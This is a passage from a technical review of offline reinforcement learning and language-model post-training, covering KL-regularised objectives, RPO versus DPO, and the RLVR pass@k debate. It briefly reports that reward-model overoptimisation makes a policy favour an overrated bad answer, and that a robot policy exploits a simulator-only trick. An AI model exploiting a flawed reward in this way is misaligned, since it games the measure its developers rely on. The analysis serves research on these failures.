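| Screw in a lightbulb | 8 | 50.0 | 37.5 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Put a plate in a rack | 20 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 45.0 | 65.0 | 90.0 |
| Pick up a credit card | 10 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
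| Pour a ball | 9 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 88.9 |
| Push a ball into a goal | 15 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Average | | 37.8 | 17.8 | 59.5 | 79.2 | 89.9 |

Unrestricted training averaged 61.8 per cent in simulation but only 17.8 per cent on the robot, less than half the base policy's rate. In the ball-pushing task, the trained policy learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball in a way that worked only in the simulator. A method that penalised departures from the demonstrations also did worse than the base policy, at 26.9 per cent. Each task had only 8 to 24 trials, so the individual rates are rough, but the differences between the averages are large.

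The base policy's existing behaviour limited how much SCORE could improve it. For cube pinching, Yu and colleagues compared two data sets that shared 70 good demonstrations. One added 40 more good grasps, and the other added 40 recordings in which the operator missed or dropped the cube and then recovered. The base policies performed equally well, but SCORE reached 40 per cent success with the first data set and 100 per cent with the second. In another test, SCORE taught a bottle-grasping policy to pick up a carrot 67 per cent of the time, because the policy already sometimes pinched the bottle's neck. It could not teach this to a cup-grasping policy, which never made a pinching movement.

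### Do the gains come from unseen actions?

The robot results come closest to separating the two sources of improvement. The full version of SCORE improved on the base policy by 52.1 points on average, and the strict version by 41.4. Choosing better among actions the base policy could already produce was therefore enough for about four fifths of the gain. The remaining 10.7 points came from adding small corrections, which had been tested in the simulator and relied on the assumption about nearby actions.

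The D4RL evidence also suggests that better use of recorded actions explains much of the reported gain. SVR matches DMG while suppressing unsupported actions, and ISEP's toy problems reward finding rare recorded actions. The best evidence that going beyond recorded actions helps is that SPAR-MLP scored 7 to 32 points higher than SPAR-PROJ on the medium-replay data. But Zhao and colleagues do not report how far SPAR-MLP's actions were from the data on those tasks, and they suggest that random sampling limited SPAR-PROJ's performance.

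Returns alone don't show whether a policy's actions stay within the data. On pen-cloned, SPAR-PROJ's generated actions scored 0.98 for distance from their nearest recorded neighbours, on a scale where 1 is the edge of the data. A similar generative version that follows the critic's gradient upward scored 6.32, yet its best return was 74.1, close to SPAR-PROJ's 76.2. The distance measure ignores the state, so it can miss an action that is common in one state but unprecedented in the state where the policy takes it.

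A better measurement would compare state-action pairs and use held-out pairs from the dataset to define a normal distance. Researchers could then replace every action beyond that distance with the nearest supported one and rerun the policy in the simulator. If the score falls from 100 to 98, unseen actions contribute little to the score. Since replacing actions also changes which states follow, researchers should check the result by retraining the policy under the same limit.

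Researchers could test whether a method can tell good unseen actions from bad ones by deleting a range of actions from a log, as in SVR's maze, and comparing the critic's predictions with the true results. They would need to delete good ranges in some runs and bad ones in others, because a method that always extrapolates optimistically would pass by luck if they deleted only good ones. A hospital could similarly hide all records of one dose and predict its results from the other doses. This would test the smoothness assumption between recorded doses, but not above the highest dose anyone has given.

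## Language models: reinforcement learning from a reference model

The developers of a language model can usually check a prediction about an untried answer by having the model write that answer and scoring it, whereas a hospital cannot try an untested dose just to check a prediction. In the terms used so far, the prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and the model is the policy, since it gives every possible answer a probability. The reference policy is normally a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, which developers call the reference model.

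The usual training objective is to maximise

E_π[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over answers drawn from the new model π. It is zero if the two models agree. If π always gives one answer that the reference model gives 1 per cent of the time, it is ln 100, or 4.6. The weight β is the price of each unit of divergence, and has nothing to do with the β in ATAC.

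### The solution and what it allows

For a single prompt, consider the policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β ln Z. If we substitute this for the reward, the objective becomes

β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique solution. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states the result in this form. PSPI's update multiplies probabilities in the same way, but uses a critic's rating instead of the reward.

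Because the solution multiplies the reference probabilities, an answer with probability zero stays at zero, but a very small probability can grow a lot. Suppose the reference model gives a certain answer once in a million attempts, and its reward is 1 higher than that of all other answers. With β = 0.1, its probability rises to about 2 per cent. With β = 0.05, the factor exp(1/β) is about 485 million, and the probability rises to 99.8 per cent.

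*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model's output layer gives every possible text some probability, unless the sampling rules cut off unlikely words. Support in the strict sense, meaning every text with nonzero probability, therefore includes almost all possible texts.

In practice, training can reward an answer only after sampling it. GRPO, a common algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt, raises the probability of those with above-average reward and lowers that of the rest. If all the answers are wrong, they all have the average reward and the model learns nothing from them. A correct answer with a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled would appear in about one in 62,500 groups of 16. It would take about 690,000 samples to have an even chance of seeing it.

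No cleverer algorithm can always avoid this cost. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, report a lower bound by Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi. In the worst case, finding a nearly optimal policy for this objective takes a number of samples of the order of

min{ C, exp(R_max/β) },

where R_max is the largest possible reward and C is the largest ratio between an answer's probability under the solution and under the reference model. In the example, C is about a million.

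### When the reward model is wrong

If the reward is correct, the exact solution's expected reward exceeds the reference model's by at least β times its divergence from the reference model, because the reference model is itself a candidate solution and its penalty is zero.

For qualities such as helpfulness, however, developers must estimate the reward. They collect people's choices between pairs of answers and fit a reward model, typically assuming that a person prefers the first answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first answer's reward minus the second's. If d is 1, this probability is 73 per cent. Training may then sample new answers, but the evidence about their quality comes from a fixed data set, so the problem of overestimated actions returns.

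Suppose the reference model's usual answers are worth 1 and the reward model rates them correctly. The reference model also has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a strange answer that is worth 0 but that the reward model rates 2. With β = 0.05, the solution gives the strange answer 99.8 per cent of the time, and the true expected reward falls from 1 to 0.002. The penalty doesn't prevent this because it is only 0.69, while the gain according to the reward model is 1.

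The penalty does limit how much any answer's probability can increase. If the reward model's ratings differ by at most Δ, the exact solution multiplies any answer's probability by at most exp(Δ/β). With Δ = 1 and β = 0.2, this factor is about 148, so overrated answers that make up a millionth of the reference model's output can make up at most 0.015 per cent of the new model's. This limits the damage only if β is large and the reference model seldom makes the mistakes that the reward model overrates, and it does not guarantee safe policy improvement.

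### An adversarial reward model

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, apply relative pessimism, as in ATAC, to the reward model. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Their objective is

maximise over π: min over r of { η · ( E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) + misfit(r) }.

The misfit is the average negative log-probability that r gives to the recorded choices, and η sets the adversary's strength. "Base" is a baseline policy, which need not be the reference model. Subtracting its reward is necessary because the preference probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward would not change them.

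An example in the paper has three possible answers, a good one worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.5 and a bad one worth 0. The reference model gives them with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the data consist of one comparison, in which someone preferred the good answer to the mediocre one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) inverts the formula for π* to train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its loss is lowest when the mediocre answer has probability zero, however the remaining probability is divided between the other two. One policy that minimises the loss therefore gives the good answer half the time and the bad answer half the time. Its expected reward is 0.5, compared with 0.675 for the reference model, so training has made the policy worse even though the comparison was correct. The implied reward model rates the bad answer above the good one by about 1.5β,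 and the data don't contradict this rating because they include no comparison with the bad answer.

With the preferred answers as the baseline, the adversarial objective always gives the good answer. It also turns out to be easy to implement:

1. Under certain conditions, the maximum and the minimum can swap places, so that the reward model moves first.
2. For a given reward model r, the best policy is then the π* from above, which we can call π_r, and the regularised reward it achieves is β ln Z.
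3. What remains for the adversary to minimise, apart from the misfit, is η times β ln Z − E_base[r]. By the logarithmic form of the solution, this equals ηβ · E_base[ −ln π_r(y) ] plus a constant.

The last expression is the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss for imitating the baseline's answers. The full method, RPO, adds a weighted version of this loss to DPO's loss. The swap is valid if the set of reward models is convex, as it is for linear models, but the functions a neural network can represent generally do not form a convex set.

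The bound on the learned policy's shortfall against any policy that the comparisons cover shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, but it also contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the largest possible reward. With R = 1, full coverage, a million reward models and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 takes about 480,000 comparisons. With R = 5, guaranteeing at most 0.5, the same fraction of the range, takes about 50 billion. The coverage term disappears when the learned policy is measured against the baseline, so the safety guarantee again requires less than a guarantee against other policies.

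Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two chat models with about 7 billion parameters, using the preferred answers in the data as the baseline. GPT-4 judged 150 pairs of answers for each model and preferred RPO's answer to DPO's in 56 per cent of pairs for one model and 54 per cent for the other. The standard error is about 4 percentage points, so neither result is clearly different from 50 per cent. RPO also scored slightly higher on two public chat benchmarks. None of the tests compared RPO's answers with the baseline's, so they do not show whether the learned policy is at least as good as the baseline.

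### Rewards that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check an answer by comparing it with the known solution or running the code on test cases. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Checking each new answer provides new evidence, so the two-worlds argument against unrecorded actions no longer applies.

RLVR could therefore teach a model to solve problems that its base model (the model before this training) never could. Researchers disagree about whether it does, and most of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer to a problem is correct with probability s, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct is 1 − (1 − s)^k. When s = 0.01, this chance is 1 per cent for one answer and 92 per cent for 256.

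Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base and trained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and visual problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more problems at k = 128. The following figures are for Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained on 2,000 competition problems and tested on 821 others.

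| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

They conclude that the trained models' abilities come from the base model and stay within its limits. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

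Their results include exceptions to this pattern. When they compared six training algorithms, all six trained models scored above the base model at k = 256 on MATH500, an easier benchmark, and three did so on the 821 test problems. The margins were at most 1.2 points, but they suggest that the loss of coverage grows with long training and isn't inevitable early on.

RLVR is a large improvement on the base model for a user who needs one answer, but a user who can check hundreds of answers automatically may do better with the base model. The expected reward J corresponds to pass@1, so a guarantee about J would not rule out a loss for users who check many answers.

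### What pass@k can show

A success at large k shows that the model can produce an answer that passes the check, but not that its reasoning was sound. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 99.97 per cent chance of solving a given problem at least once in 8,192 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes. They found at least one correct chain of reasoning from the base model for 24 of 25 hard school-mathematics problems and for 5 of 6 hard AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case.

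Such judgements are difficult. One of the two AIME solutions that the paper prints as correct contains two arithmetic errors, 1,924 for 2,024 and 805 for 905, which cancel out. The results followed the same pattern on programming tests, which are harder to pass by luck.

A failure at large k shows only that success is rare. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 wrong answers, the 95 per cent upper limit on the success probability is still about 1 in 2,700. A problem that enters the "solvable" set after training may have had a one-in-a-million chance of being solved before. Whether the model learned something new or made a rare success common therefore depends partly on how small a success probability counts as being unable to solve the problem.

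### Longer training

NVIDIA researchers presented ProRL in 2025 in response to this pessimism. They argued that coverage shrinks mainly in subjects where the base model is already well trained, and that longer training on more varied tasks can improve a model much further. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that with a fixed reference model, the KL penalty comes to dominate after a few hundred steps and training stalls. One of ProRL's main changes is therefore to periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training.

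Each replacement of the reference model also moves the point from which the penalty is measured. If every round reached its exact solution, n rounds would give π_ref · exp(n·r/β), normalized, the same policy as a single round with a penalty coefficient of β/n. Ten rounds at β = 0.5 would allow as much change as one round at β = 0.05. This is mostly an advantage with a checkable reward, but with a faulty reward model it would remove the protection that the penalty still offered.

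*The Invisible Leash?*, by Wu and colleagues, including several of ProRL's developers, counts the problems a model gains and loses. It uses 4,096 or 8,192 attempts for mathematics and mostly 1,024 or 2,048 for other subjects.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5 billion parameters, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
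| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained, although the larger ones lost few. Results varied by task. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96 per cent of problems at the first attempt and the base model 12 per cent, but both reached 100 per cent within 2,048 attempts. On boxnet, ProRL was still ahead at 16,384 attempts, with 49 per cent against the base model's 35. On a leg-counting task, it was ahead at one attempt (28 per cent against 4) but behind at 1,024 (30 against 40).

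The same paper compared RLVR with supervised training, using the same base model and problem collection. On Minerva at k = 256, the base model solved 63.2 per cent of the problems, the RLVR model 55.2 per cent and the supervised model 66.9 per cent. Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every k. Both results are consistent with the sampling limit, because a model trained on solutions from another source doesn't have to generate them itself.

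### Why coverage shrinks

The KL-regularised objective does not require any loss of coverage. Wu and colleagues prove that, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for others, the exact solution multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which is at least 1. The chance of solving a problem in k attempts therefore cannot fall for any k. The losses must come from how training approximates the solution, or from leaving out the penalty, as Yue and colleagues did in most of their training runs. When they added a penalty with β = 0.001, pass@128 was much lower still. With β that small, raising an answer's probability from one in a million to nearly 1 incurs a penalty of only 0.014, so the penalty hardly restrains training.

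In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the loss to small groups of samples. Suppose 70 per cent of a model's answers to a problem use a common correct method, 1 per cent use a rare correct method, and the rest are wrong. A group of 16 answers misses the rare method 85 per cent of the time. If the group's rewards are positive overall, the update lowers the probability of every answer not in the group, including those that use the rare method. The model can still solve this problem with the common method, but another problem may require the rare one. A group of 512 answers misses the rare method only 0.6 per cent of the time.

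They continued training a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. Its mathematics scores eventually declined with 16 samples per prompt but kept rising with 512. Yue and colleagues had also seen pass@128 improve when they increased the number of samples from 8 to 32, though the base model still scored higher.

Other work suggests that falling totals hide real gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some unsolved ones became solvable while a growing number of others stopped being solvable. When the model learned only from problems on which all eight sampled answers had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Learning from problems it already solved more often could lower pass@256. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that learning hard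 problems can extend a model's reach, but that forgetting easier ones hides this gain in subjects on which the model has trained heavily. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting both a trained model's final score and the problems that the base model solved but the trained model does not.

### How a model can reach answers it never sampled

A model can learn to solve a problem without ever sampling its solution, if it learns the steps on other problems. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It then completes the solution about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the reliability of each step to 95 per cent, it succeeds 36 per cent of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains new abilities this way. By its account, both sides of the dispute are partly right,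 since the steps come from the base model, but the base model almost never produced the long solutions.

The base model must be good enough for this to start. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) constructs a simple task in which a wrong procedure sometimes produces the right answer. A poor base model earns rewards for the wrong procedure, uses it more and more, and gets stuck on it.

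Yuan and Xie (Xie also worked on ATAC and ARMOR) argue that language models represent problems in a way that makes combining parts unnecessarily hard. A language model normally conditions on everything written so far, so two sequences of moves that lead to the same position in a puzzle are different inputs, and the model has to learn separately what to do after each. With an explicit Markov state, such as the current board, they become the same input, which is what makes stitching possible in offline learning.

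They trained Qwen3-4B on three kinds of puzzle, first with a short phase of imitation and then with GRPO, using a reward only for solving the whole puzzle. One version of the model received the starting board and the moves so far. The other received the current board. At test time, a separate model supplied that board by predicting the effect of each move. The table gives pass@128 before and after reinforcement learning.

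| Puzzle | Moves only, before | Moves only, after | Current board, before | Current board, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 98 | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 4 | 28 | 81 |
| Futoshiki | 5 | 7 | 11 | 85 |
| Futoshiki, harder than in training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 53 |

The last row is the clearest case of expansion in any of these studies. The model had solved none of the harder Futoshiki puzzles in 128 attempts each, and training on easier ones enabled it to solve more than half. Where coverage was already nearly complete, as in Sudoku, it fell slightly even with the current board.

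However, Yuan and Xie allowed the models to write only the next move, without any reasoning, because a model that reasons freely often works out the future boards for itself. This restriction put the ordinary version at a disadvantage. The results therefore show that a good state representation can remove a ceiling, but not that ordinary reasoning models face the same one. The method also needs a task with a compact state, such as a puzzle board. It is less obvious what the state of an unfinished mathematical argument should contain.

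### Results from the strongest models

The pass@k studies cover open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best models of 2026. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported the result in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The model could not have copied the proof from its training data, because nobody had found one before.

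The result shows what the finished system can do, but not how much of that ability came from reinforcement learning. The size of the model, its earlier training and the amount of computation spent on the problem may all have contributed. Outsiders would see the same result whether reinforcement learning created the ability from nothing or raised the chance of finding such a proof from one in a billion to one in a hundred. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to run the model from before reinforcement learning on the same problem, with the same tools and at least as many attempts. Even if every attempt failed, that would only put an upper limit on the earlier model's chance of success.
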